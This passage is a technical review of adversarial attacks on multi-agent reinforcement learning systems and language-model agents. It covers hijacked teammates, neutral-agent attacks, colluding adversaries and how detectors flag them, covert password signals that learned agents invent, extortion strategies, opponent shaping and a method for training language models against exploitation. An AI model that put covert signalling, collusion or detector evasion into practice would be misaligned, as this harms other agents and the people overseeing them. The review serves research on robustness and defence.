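In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024), the researchers did not train an adversary against TiZero. Their method, MADRID, instead searches for starting positions from which a weaker team does better than TiZero would. For a starting position $\theta$ and a weaker reference team $\pi_R$, it estimates the *regret* of TiZero's policy $\pi_T$ as

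$$V^{\theta}(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T),$$

where $V^{\theta}(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is 1 if team $A$ scores first, −1 if team $B$ does, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps. A full match lasts 3,000. The first term is the weaker team's result against TiZero and the second is TiZero's result against itself, so a positive difference means that TiZero could have done better by playing like the weaker team. True regret would compare TiZero with the best possible team. A weaker reference team gives only a lower bound, just as a trained attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability.

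The reference teams were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three bots that come with the game. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups starting positions by the cell the ball is in. For each combination of cell and reference team, it keeps the starting position with the highest regret so far. It makes new candidates by moving the players and the ball slightly.

From random starting positions, TiZero was on average a little better than the reference teams. From the positions the search found, the reference team scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and it outperformed TiZero in about 90% of these positions. In the recorded games, TiZero made recognisable mistakes, such as passing to players who were clearly offside, shooting from narrow angles when a teammate was better placed, and sometimes shooting into its own goal. Its players always sprint, and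 they defend by blocking rather than tackling, so in one game three defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them.

Samvelyan and colleagues found tactical errors all over the pitch in a team that had seemed to master the game. Their search doesn't establish whether an opposing team could exploit these errors, because it places TiZero's own players as well as the opponents, which no opponent can do in a match. Luck may also account for some of the regret, because the search keeps the positions with the highest estimates, and each estimate is an average of only four runs in a game with a lot of chance. The slow runner is the most worrying discovery as a possible attack, because any opponent can choose to run slowly.

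### One compromised teammate

Liu and colleagues studied attacks in which an adversary takes over one member of a team, for instance by hijacking its network connection, while the other members keep following frozen policies. They attacked MADDPG teams in two small games. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In physical deception, two agents spread out over two landmarks so that an opponent can't tell which is the real target. They also attacked a QMIX team of three marines that fights three enemy marines in StarCraft II.

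Some of the attackers could read every agent's policy and the team's reward. Others first watched the team play and built substitutes from what they saw, by working out which reward would explain the compromised agent's behaviour and training a network to imitate its teammates. The researchers then compared four ways of misusing the compromised agent:

- The random attack makes it follow a random policy unlike its normal one, at randomly chosen moments.
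- The strategically timed attack changes its action when it strongly prefers one action over the others, on the theory that the choice matters most then.
- The counterfactual attack looks for actions that will change its teammates' behaviour as much as possible over the next few steps.
- The zero-sum attack trains a policy to make the team's total reward as low as possible.

The study's headline range, a fall in team reward of between 33% and 89.6%, comes from the strategically timed attack. Reward fell by about 33% in navigation, 85% to 87% in physical deception and 84% to 90% in StarCraft. The random attack puts these figures in perspective. With full access to the team's policies, the four attacks had these effects:

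| Game and measure | Share of steps attacked | No attack | Random | Timed | Counterfactual | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: landmarks covered | All | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Deception: distance from target | All | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| StarCraft: team's win rate | All | 95.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| StarCraft: team's win rate | A quarter | 95.5% | 32% | 18% | 19% | 21% |

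When the attacker controlled every step, a teammate acting at random did about as much damage as a carefully trained one in navigation and StarCraft. In deception, it did more damage than the two attacks designed to harm teammates. Liu and colleagues attribute the timed attack's strength to its choice of moments, but there is no such choice when every step is attacked. Timing helped when the attacker could act only occasionally. In StarCraft, when an attacker that had only watched the team attacked a quarter of the steps, the team won 13.5% of its battles against the timed attack and 47.5% against the random one. The trained attacks therefore needed fewer steps to do serious damage, but there is little sign that they could do more damage in total.

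None of the four arms includes an idle teammate, which matters a great deal in StarCraft. In most of the attacks, the compromised marine ran away until its teammates were dead and then walked into the enemy. That left two marines to fight three, and they might well have lost even if they had understood what was happening.

In the navigation task, a team of three agents covered only about half a landmark on average when one of them acted randomly. If each agent accounted for a third of the landmarks covered, losing one should have left about 1.07, so the other two did much worse than their share. In one replay, the compromised agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached one, and the teammate stood between two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode. Agents that trained together seem to depend heavily on one another's usual behaviour, which an adversary can exploit with little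 skill.

When teammates send each other messages, an attacker can alter the messages instead of taking over an agent. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies this attack, assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the victims' networks. This is input tampering rather than an adversarial policy, but the study includes random messages as a useful control. Carefully chosen messages did at least as much damage as random ones in almost every scenario. However, some teams did better under attack than without it, and Standen and colleagues conclude that the teams were not as well trained as they had assumed. A badly trained team can have so much room for improvement that even a malicious change helps it, which is another reason not to treat every change in score as a measure of the attack.

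### Bystanders

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party*, gave the attacker control of agents that belong to neither side. These agents, such as a neutral soldier in a StarCraft battle or another car on the same road, have no part in the victims' task but can affect the victims through their shared surroundings.

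Such an attacker doesn't know the victims' rewards and usually can't see the whole game. Peng and colleagues therefore reward it for two common ways in which a task fails: the victims suffer damage, or something delays them. During an episode, the neutral agents see only what is near them. At the end, they learn what happened to the victims. A network with a memory of earlier steps, $M$, estimates how much each step contributed, and training reduces the error

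$$\left(R - \sum_{t} M(o_t)\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward calculated from the final outcome and $o_t$ is what the neutral agents observed at step $t$. The estimates have to add up to the actual result, so the attacker gets feedback at every step without ever seeing the full state of the game. Everyone except the neutral agents follows a fixed policy.

| Scenario | Victims' task | Win rate without attack | Win rate under attack |
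|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, "1m" | One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, "1c_vs_30zg" | One large walker against 30 small creatures, with a time limit | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, "8m" | Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, "MMM" | Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway | Three cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | One car | 72% | 28% |

On the StarCraft maps, the victims' win rate fell by 87 to 96 percentage points. Peng and colleagues summarise the driving results as reductions of 80% and 40%, but the win rates in their table fall by 88 and 44 points.

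A second experiment partly addresses whether neutral agents that stood still or moved at random would have caused some of this damage. The researchers trained neutral agents with a more traditional reward, and these lowered the victims' win rate by only 20% on the map with eight marines a side and 15% on the map with mixed units. Agents trained with the new method lowered it by 80% on both maps, so the mere presence of neutral soldiers can't explain the result there. But on a map where six units face eight, both kinds of training reduced the win rate by 90%, and at the intersection the reductions were 30% with the traditional reward and 45% with the new method. In these two scenarios, much of the damage didn't depend on the new method.

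"Bystander" also understates the role of the attackers in the driving tests, who controlled three of the eight cars on the highway and three of the six at the intersection. Three cars moving together can box in another or force it to brake, and even an excellent driver may have no good response. The driving results are therefore weaker evidence of flaws in the victims' policies than the StarCraft results are.

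The neutral agents trained as a group, using QMIX and a shared reward, so they are a coalition as well as bystanders. Peng and colleagues found that the attack became easier as the number of neutral agents grew. This finding does not separate the benefit of coordination from that of numbers. Separating them requires comparing the same number of adversaries with and without coordination.

### Adversaries that pool what they see

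In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with two, three or four malicious agents in a StarCraft team. They first trained a whole team with MAPPO, without any adversaries, and froze its policy. They then replaced some members with adversaries, while the rest kept following the frozen policy.

In the simplest form of collusion studied, the adversaries pool their observations. Each one normally sees only the units near it. Under pooling, a network combines their observations into a shared summary, and each adversary chooses its action from its own observation and the summary. This corresponds to a team that can talk during play.

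Pooling can't make the best possible attack any weaker. Let $J$ be the team's expected total reward, and let $D = J^{\text{normal}} - J^{\text{adv}}$ be the amount that the attack takes away. An adversary that receives extra information can always ignore it and do exactly what it would have done otherwise. Every plan that was available without pooling is still available with it, and so

$$\max_{\text{pooled plans}} D \;\ge\; \max_{\text{separate plans}} D.$$

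The argument holds only if each adversary keeps its own observation as well as the summary, because a summary alone might lose information. It doesn't establish how large the benefit is. It also applies to optimal attackers, and a trained attacker could do worse with pooling if the extra inputs made learning harder.

For the comparison, Niu and colleagues adapted five existing attacks so that several adversaries could use them at once, each with its own observations and without coordinating. One of these, *adversarial minority influence*, was designed for a single malicious team member that disrupts the team only through its actions. It was the strongest of the five in about half of the settings.

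They scored the attacks by the adversaries' reward, which rises as the team does worse, rather than by the team's win rate. The table shows the percentage by which pooling raised this reward above that of the best uncoordinated attack. The last column, calculated from the same results, shows how much the best uncoordinated attack gained from adding a third adversary.

| Map | Pooling, two adversaries | Pooling, three | Pooling, four | A third adversary, no pooling |
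|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s6z vs 1c3s5z | 5.6% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 12% |
| 1c3s5z | 6.4% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 8m | 2.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 17% |
| MMM | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 14% |

Pooling helped in all twelve settings, and more on the first two maps, which have mixed units and more complicated formations. In another test, on the first map, simply averaging the adversaries' observations did better than no pooling, and the full method did better still. The smallest gains are negligible, however. With four adversaries on the MMM map, the rewards were 19.16 and 19.14, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02 across repeated runs.

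In every row, adding a third uncoordinated adversary did more damage than pooling did. Each new adversary also replaces a member who was helping, so the extra damage may not come from the attack itself. Niu and colleagues compare their colluders only with other trained attackers, not with idle or random teammates, so it is unclear how much of a reward of 17 or 19 the adversaries would have earned by doing nothing. A rise from 16.4 to 17.3 would be a large improvement in the attack if an idle pair earned 15, but a minor one if it earned 5.

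One result suggests that uncoordinated adversaries can interfere with each other. On the first map, the reward from adversarial minority influence fell from 18.3 to 17.6 when a fourth adversary joined, although the results with four adversaries varied a good deal between runs. The pooled attack always improved with more adversaries. Niu and colleagues also tested concealed forms of collusion, which generally did less damage but were less likely to be detected.

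These modest gains fit Celli and Gatti's finding that communication adds little in randomly generated games. But the experiment tests only the effect of sharing information. All the adversaries had the same goal even in the uncoordinated attacks, and a shared goal may help them much more than shared information does.

The setting also differs from the one that concerns people who worry about coalitions. The colluders in *CAMA* sabotage a team that expects their help, whereas a poker player facing two secret partners expects no help from anyone. None of the experiments described here uses a free-for-all such as Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances while each tries to win. Some cooperation between rivals is normal in such a game, so an agent that has learned to play it well might be better prepared for a coalition than these StarCraft teams were, or it might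 be easier to betray, and experiments on team games can't show which.

### Defences

Almost none of these victims had been trained against adversarial policies before the attack, and all of them kept a fixed policy while the attacker trained. Even the 2026 collusion experiments used a standard MAPPO team. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well a determined developer could protect such agents.

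Ma and colleagues tested three defences for their predators, including retraining them against the adversary and continuing to fine-tune them after deployment. The attack still worked after five rounds of retraining, much as attacks on KataGo still worked after nine. Fine-tuning helped only a little, probably because the policy did not change enough.

The third was a *policy ensemble*, a set of different policies from which the victim picks one to use. If the attacker had practised against every policy in the set, the ensemble changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3%. If the attacker had practised against only a third of them, the attack became weaker in 26 of 30 settings and slightly stronger in the other four. The largest reduction was 43%, but many were below 10%. The protection comes from policies that the attacker has not seen, so Ma and colleagues recommend replacing some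 of the policies from time to time and making them as different from each other as possible. A developer could deploy an ensemble and also use population training, which varies what the agent learns from.

PATROL, a method by Guo and colleagues, tries to bring a victim closer to equilibrium during training and comes with a proof. It is designed for two-player contests, so it may not protect a victim that faces a coalition.

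Peng and colleagues tried a single round of adversarial retraining and some other existing countermeasures against their neutral agents, and report that none stopped the attack. One round is a weak test, because in other games a second attack has often succeeded after retraining. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest further training on the situations where TiZero makes mistakes, but left this to future work. The experiment would take fairly little compute, because the search has already produced thousands of varied situations and would not need a new adversary for each.

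A team could also try to detect a traitor. Niu and colleagues ran an existing detector that watches each agent's actions and flags any that don't look like normal play. It raised alarms about the colluders throughout their games, but the honest agents never received these alarms and could not have used them, because their policies were frozen.

Detection helps only if the team can act on it. The simplest response is to exclude the suspect, but Liu and colleagues warn that an agent may behave oddly because it sees little of its surroundings or has lost its connection, not because an attacker controls it. They propose, but did not test, checking each agent's next few actions during play and blocking those that would lead to danger, whether the cause is malice or a fault.

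Even with perfect detection, a team of three marines that excludes a traitor would fight as two, so its best result is roughly what it would achieve with an idle teammate. Most of these studies lack a control with an idle teammate, which would also show how much a detector could improve the team's results. If a team with an idle member does nearly as badly as a team with an adversary, detection would help little, and the developer would do better to train the team to manage with fewer members.

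## What changes when the same agents meet repeatedly

The victims in the StarCraft and driving experiments could not punish an adversary, because their policies stayed fixed and ignored earlier games. An agent that meets the same opponents again can remember what they did, retaliate, and change how it plays. But attackers that meet repeatedly also have time to recognise each other, and an opponent may be able to steer an agent that adapts.

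### Retaliation

The standard model is the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

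Now suppose that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and that one player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. An opponent who always cooperates expects a total of $3/(1-\delta)$. An opponent who defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ \ge\ 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

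The threat of retaliation is therefore enough to sustain cooperation when the players have at least an even chance of meeting again.

The *folk theorem* generalises this. Roughly, if players care enough about the future, any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma that floor is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. Equilibrium outcomes can still be very unfair, with one player averaging 1.1 and the other more than 4.

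With three players, each player's floor depends on what the other two can do together. In the coin game, a pair with a secret shared coin can hold the third player to −1 a round. In repeated play, the threat of losing a partner deters a colluder from betrayal only if the victim can't become its new partner, as when the victim is frozen and ignores offers. Otherwise, a colluder can sell the secret to the victim and earn 1 in that round, then share a new coin with the victim and earn 0.5 in every later round, as much as before.

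The political scientist Robert Axelrod organised two computer tournaments around 1980, and a retaliatory strategy called *tit-for-tat* won both. It cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) summarises a much larger set of simulations, which compared more than 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments. Strategies that did well in Axelrod's conditions often failed against a wider variety of opponents. The winners still reciprocated, but they also adapted to the players around them.

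### The 2004 tournament

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two keep punishing each other. In 2004, organisers recreated Axelrod's competition with random errors in the moves and let researchers enter more than one player. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with a method that lets agents "collude, rather than compete".

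*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes teams of programs that could not send messages, so each program began a match with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. Each team had one leader. The other members cooperated unconditionally with one another and defected against outsiders. When they recognised their leader, they kept cooperating while it defected. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders.

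Over 200 rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 600 points each. A leader who defects throughout against a cooperating member would earn 5 × 200 = 1,000, and the member would earn nothing. In practice the leader only approaches 1,000, because the opening signal takes up some rounds and errors lower its score. If one move in ten goes wrong, the leader averages about 4.4 points a round. The pair's total is at most 1,000 points, compared with 1,200 if both cooperated. The sacrifice makes sense only because the tournament rewards the highest individual score.

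Choosing the length of the password involves a trade-off. A short one is easy for an outsider to play by accident, while a long one wastes rounds and gives errors more chances to spoil it. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination*, calculate the probability $P_d$ of telling an outsider from a teammate and the probability $P_r$ that two teammates recognise each other. With a password of $L$ moves and an error rate of $\gamma$,

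$$P_d = 1 - \frac{2}{2^L}, \qquad P_r = (1-\gamma)^{2L}.$$

The 2 in the first formula is there because the leader and the members have separate passwords. Without errors, passwords of about seven moves worked best. When one move in ten went wrong, the best length was three, and teammates recognised each other only 53% of the time. An error-correcting code adds redundant moves so that a receiver can reconstruct a damaged message. A 15-move code that tolerates three errors raised recognition to 89%.

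The journal paper also reports simulations with 18 outsiders and an error rate of one in ten. The scores are average points per round:

| Team players | Leader | Ordinary members | Best outsider | Tit-for-tat as an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.35 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 2.25 | 2.30 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.26 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 2.29 | 2.22 | 2.10 |

The leader's strategy against outsiders was mediocre in this field, so its success came from its teammates. The outsiders' scores fell as the team grew, although no outsider changed how it played.

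In the real competition, Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs, and the winning leader scored 13% more than the best rival. In 2005 the organisers capped entries at 20 per institution, and more researchers entered teams. Southampton's leader won the noisy event again, but its margin fell to 5%. Since the organisers had invited multiple entries, it is debatable whether entering teams counts as collusion.

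One proposed remedy is to run the tournament in stages and drop the worst performers, which should remove the members who sacrifice themselves. This helps when there are no errors. When there are errors, outsiders have trouble sustaining cooperation with anyone, but ordinary team members cooperate reliably with one another and gain more from doing so than they give up to the leader. When Rogers and colleagues repeatedly removed the player with the lowest total score so far, a team of three won every time, compared with 86% of ordinary tournaments. When they removed the player with the lowest score in each stage, the team won 49% of the time.

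The tournament also protected the colluders because each pair of programs played only one match, so outsiders had little chance to learn the leader's password and use it to exploit the ordinary members. A victim that meets the same coalition many times could record its opening moves and imitate them. The colluders could respond by changing the password on an agreed schedule.

### Learned signals

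*Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (Goodman, 2018) tested whether reinforcement learning would discover something similar to the Southampton passwords, which people had designed. Two learners entered a tournament against five scripted strategies, including tit-for-tat and a player that always defects. The learners could not see who their opponents were or send messages. The player with the highest total score won everyone's points, and the two learners split any winnings equally.

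Goodman trained the agents with *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. They took turns learning, each for 300 tournaments at a time while the other stayed fixed. He also gave them a handicap of three points per opponent, because otherwise a learner could defect in the last round, when nobody could retaliate, and win without colluding.

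In matches longer than five rounds, the learners reliably found winning strategies, which always had the same form. One agent, the "master", defected in the first round and cooperated in the second. The other, the "servant", cooperated in the first round. From the third round on, the servant cooperated whatever happened and the master defected. Against outsiders, the servant defected often enough to stop them winning.

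Agents from different training runs could often work together too. Goodman combined masters and servants from 20 separate runs. In 85% of cases at least one mixed pair won the tournament, and in 58% of those cases both pairs did. He thinks each run arrives at much the same signal because agents also play these opening moves against tit-for-tat and the other strategies, where the wrong opening would hurt their play.

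Keeping agents apart during training may not prevent collusion, since similar training against similar opponents could be enough for them to recognise each other. But the game was tiny, with at most a few rounds per match, and the learners tried more than 90% of the possible situations. They also shared a reward, so the experiment shows only that agents rewarded as a team can invent a covert signal. It doesn't show that agents with separate interests will start colluding.

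### Extorting a victim that adapts

An attacker can also profit from repetition without an ally. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced *zero-determinant strategies*, which let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does.

Such a strategy needs to remember only the last round. Let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be the attacker's probabilities of cooperating after both players cooperated, after only the attacker did, after only the victim did, and after neither did. Let $f_1$ to $f_4$ be how often these four outcomes occur in the long run. The attacker cooperated in the first two outcomes, so its overall rate of cooperation is $f_1+f_2$. Calculated from its probabilities, the same rate is $f_1p_1+f_2p_2+f_3p_3+f_4p_4$. Therefore

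$$f_1(p_1-1)+f_2(p_2-1)+f_3p_3+f_4p_4=0.$$

Suppose the attacker chooses 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 for the four probabilities. After multiplication by 26, the equation becomes $-4f_1-13f_2+7f_3=0$. The attacker's payoffs in the four outcomes, minus 1, are 2, −1, 4 and 0, and the victim's are 2, 4, −1 and 0. Subtracting three times the victim's numbers from the attacker's gives −4, −13, 7 and 0, the coefficients in the equation. The average payoffs $s_A$ and $s_V$ must then satisfy

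$$s_A - 1 = 3\,(s_V - 1).$$

For every point per round the victim scores above 1, the attacker scores three above 1. A victim that adapts to raise its own score will learn to always cooperate, which earns it 21/11, or about 1.9, a round and earns the attacker about 3.7. This attack works because the victim learns while the attacker's policy stays fixed, whereas in the Go attack the adversary learned to beat a frozen victim.

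The victim can refuse by always defecting, which leaves both players with 1 point each. A victim that understands the attacker's strategy may accept that loss if it expects the attacker to give in. Two extortioners facing each other also end up with 1 point each. Extortion therefore works well for outscoring a compliant opponent, but it is a risky way to earn points against a mix of opponents.

*Cooperation and Control in Multiplayer Social Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2014) extends these strategies to groups of any size and shows that players gain control by forming an alliance. A simple public-goods game shows why numbers matter. Each of $n$ players can pay 1 into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by $r$ and shares it equally among everybody. If $k$ allies pay nothing and everyone else contributes, each outsider's profit is

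$$\frac{r(n-k)}{n}-1.$$

With ten players and $r=2$, everyone makes a profit of 1 if all contribute. One player who withholds reduces the others' profit only to 0.8, which is a weak threat, but five allies who withhold can reduce the outsiders' profit to zero. Hilbe and colleagues show that an alliance can use this kind of leverage to fix a relation between its own payoffs and the outsiders', as a lone extortioner does in the two-player game. This gives a coalition a way to profit from a victim that is trying to do well for itself, which the coin game doesn't require.

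### Learning to shape an opponent

Press and Dyson derived their strategies by hand for a game with two moves. *Opponent shaping* trains an agent to influence how another agent learns.

An ordinary learner treats its opponent's current policy as fixed and improves its own. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) instead take the opponent's next update into account in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA). If the two agents' network weights are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and their expected returns are $V_1$ and $V_2$, a LOLA agent tries to increase

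$$V_1\!\left(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\right).$$

A LOLA agent evaluates its own policy against the policy its opponent would have after one learning step of size $\eta$. It can therefore favour a change to its own policy that earns nothing now but leads the opponent to learn behaviour that benefits the agent. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents learned to cooperate and retaliate, as in tit-for-tat. LOLA also earned the highest average return in a tournament against other learning methods.

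LOLA looks only one step ahead and needs a model of how the opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS; Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both restrictions by treating the opponent's entire learning process as one long game. On each turn, the attacker chooses a policy, the two agents play a match, and the victim updates its policy. The attacker trains to maximise its total reward over all the matches. Against ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned the kind of extortion Press and Dyson had described. When M-FOS agents trained against each other, they reached the cooperative outcome.

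These methods can therefore produce cooperation or exploitation, depending on whether the opponent can use them too. They work as attacks only if the victim learns from its games with the attacker and the attacker can practise on many copies of that learning process. A developer can prevent shaping by freezing the agent, but this exposes it to ordinary victim-play.

### What a good learning rule guarantees

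A victim could choose a learning rule with a guarantee. Let $a_t$ be the victim's move in round $t$, $b_t$ the opponent's, and $u$ the victim's payoff. The victim's *regret* after $T$ rounds compares its total with what the best single move would have earned against the same opposing moves:

$$R_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t).$$

A *no-regret* learner keeps its average regret, $R_T/T$, close to zero in the long run. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means its average payoff can't fall noticeably below the value of the game, because some single reply would have earned at least that much against whatever mixture of moves the opponent used. Repetition helps the victim here, although nobody can run such a rule over all the complete strategies in a game as large as Go.

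The no-regret guarantee is weaker against a coalition. In the coin game, it protects the victim from two colluders who always show heads, but not from two who coordinate using a secret coin flip. The victim's average loss is then the same for heads and tails, so it has no regret but still loses.

Outside zero-sum games, even a single opponent can exploit a no-regret learner. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners*, compare the opponent's payoff with its *Stackelberg* payoff, the most it could get by announcing a fixed mixture of moves and letting the learner reply. Under mild assumptions, the opponent can always get at least about this much. It can sometimes get more if the learner has at least three moves and uses a *mean-based* rule, which favours whichever move has the best record so far.

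The following game shows how. The first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the victim's.

| Opponent's move | Victim plays left | Victim plays middle | Victim plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play down while the victim plays right. If it always plays down, the victim learns to play middle, and no mixture the opponent announces earns it more than 0. Suppose instead it plays up for 500 rounds and then down for 500. The victim first learns to play left. After the switch, left soon has a worse record than right, but middle's record still includes its losses from the first half and doesn't catch up with right's until the very end. The victim therefore plays right for about 450 rounds, and the opponent averages about 0.9 a round.

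The victim ends with a total of about zero and would have done no better by always playing middle or always playing right, so it has no regret by its own measure. Deng and colleagues show that a stricter rule prevents the opponent's extra gain. A learner has *no swap regret* if it would not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one move with another. The victim breaks this rule because it would have gained a great deal by playing middle every time it played right. Under the stricter rule, the opponent can still get its Stackelberg payoff, so some exploitation remains possible.

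### Unfamiliar partners and trained adversaries

The games in this theory have only a few moves. Experiments with larger *mixed-motive* games, in which agents' interests partly conflict and partly agree, mostly don't measure attacks.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 simulated games and over 250 test scenarios. Researchers train a *focal population* in a game, then put some of its members together with a *background population* that they have never met. The focal agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. Episodes are long enough for agents to reciprocate or retaliate. In one harvesting game, for example, an episode lasts 2,000 steps, and players can temporarily freeze others with a beam.

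The standard learning methods tested often performed badly with unfamiliar agents. The agents they produced scored close to random in cooperative cooking, rock-paper-scissors and capture-the-flag games. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random did better than all the trained agents because they got in the way of a competent partner and it did not. This was a serious failure of cooperation, even though nobody had trained the partner to cause it.

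The paper includes agents called "exploiters", which are trained directly on a test scenario to show roughly how high a score is possible. They are not meant to attack the focal population. In five scenarios of repeated rock-paper-scissors, exploiters trained with one algorithm did no better than random, while those trained with another did very well. An attack may therefore fail only because of the learning method the attacker chose.

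A contest in 2023 used four of these games. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 8 of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best earlier baseline on 51 unseen scenarios. The winning entry was a set of hand-written policies that included functions for telling the team's own agents from the background players, similar to the Southampton passwords. Many high-scoring entries did little to benefit the background players. In a recording of a territory game, two focal agents first eliminated the only background player and then shared the land between them.

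The organisers had ranked entries only by the focal agents' average score, and they concluded that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged such behaviour. To the outsider, though, the agents were acting as a small coalition. The coalition emerged because the score rewarded the group and its members could identify each other, and the same two conditions held in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments.

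Passing Melting Pot's tests doesn't show that an agent would withstand an attack. The background players follow fixed policies and the test averages results over a set of scenarios, whereas an attacker looks for the behaviour that hurts a particular agent most. Failing the tests doesn't show that an agent is exploitable either, because two agents with incompatible conventions can both lose without either gaining.

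In *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) examined three algorithms that use ideas from human social behaviour to help agents cooperate. They argue that these additions introduce new weaknesses, and give experimental examples of attacks that exploit them. If an agent learns to respond to other agents' welfare or influence, an adversary has another way to affect it, much as opponents could affect the simulated wrestlers who watched them.

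*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of the board game Diplomacy so that players score points for territory they don't use to support armies. All seven players can then do well by staying peaceful, whereas the ordinary game rewards conquest. When the researchers prompted language models to play, the best models of the time achieved high total welfare, but more aggressive players could exploit them. Models have improved much since then, so we can't infer from this result how current ones would play. It does show that a group can look successful when its members play among themselves and still have little defence against a member who turns aggressive.

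### Training against exploitation

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, try to train this weakness out of language models. Their method, SEPO, which they published in May 2026, rewards a policy $\pi$ according to

$$J(\pi)=u(\pi)-\lambda_e e(\pi)-\lambda_c c(\pi)-\lambda_x x(\pi).$$

Here $u$ is the agent's average payoff, $e$ measures how much adversarial opponents gain against it, $c$ measures harmful coordination with a collusive partner, and $x$ is the cost to others. The weights $\lambda$ differ between games. The researchers trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, to imitate scripted strategies, and then applied SEPO in five two-player settings: the prisoner's dilemma, an auction, two kinds of negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards.

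The table gives the adversaries' advantage at each stage. Lower is better, and figures are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Model | Original model | After imitation | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Negotiation, one issue | Gemma | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
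| Negotiation, one issue | Qwen | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Negotiation, several issues | Gemma | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| Negotiation, several issues | Qwen | 0.78 | 1.72 | 2.03 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0 |

SEPO left the model less exploitable than the original in five of the ten cases, unchanged in one and more exploitable in four. (Another table gives slightly different figures for Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, but they also show no improvement over the original.) Some of the largest gains came from reversing the effects of the imitation stage, which had taught the models to give way too easily. The adversaries' advantage of zero against Qwen in Kuhn poker was measured at step 75 of training. By the end of training, it had risen to 0.85, higher than before any training.

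It is also hard to tell how much the penalties contributed. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same game and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. If every attempt carries the same penalty, it cancels out and has no effect on learning. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and report solving it by measuring exploitation separately for each attempt. But their printed algorithm computes one penalty and subtracts it from every attempt's reward. They also report no results for a model trained on payoff alone, which would show how much improvement comes from further practice.

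The larger limitation is the choice of adversaries. SEPO estimates

$$e(\pi)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{o\in\mathcal{E}}\left[u(o,\pi)-u_{\text{fair}}\right],$$

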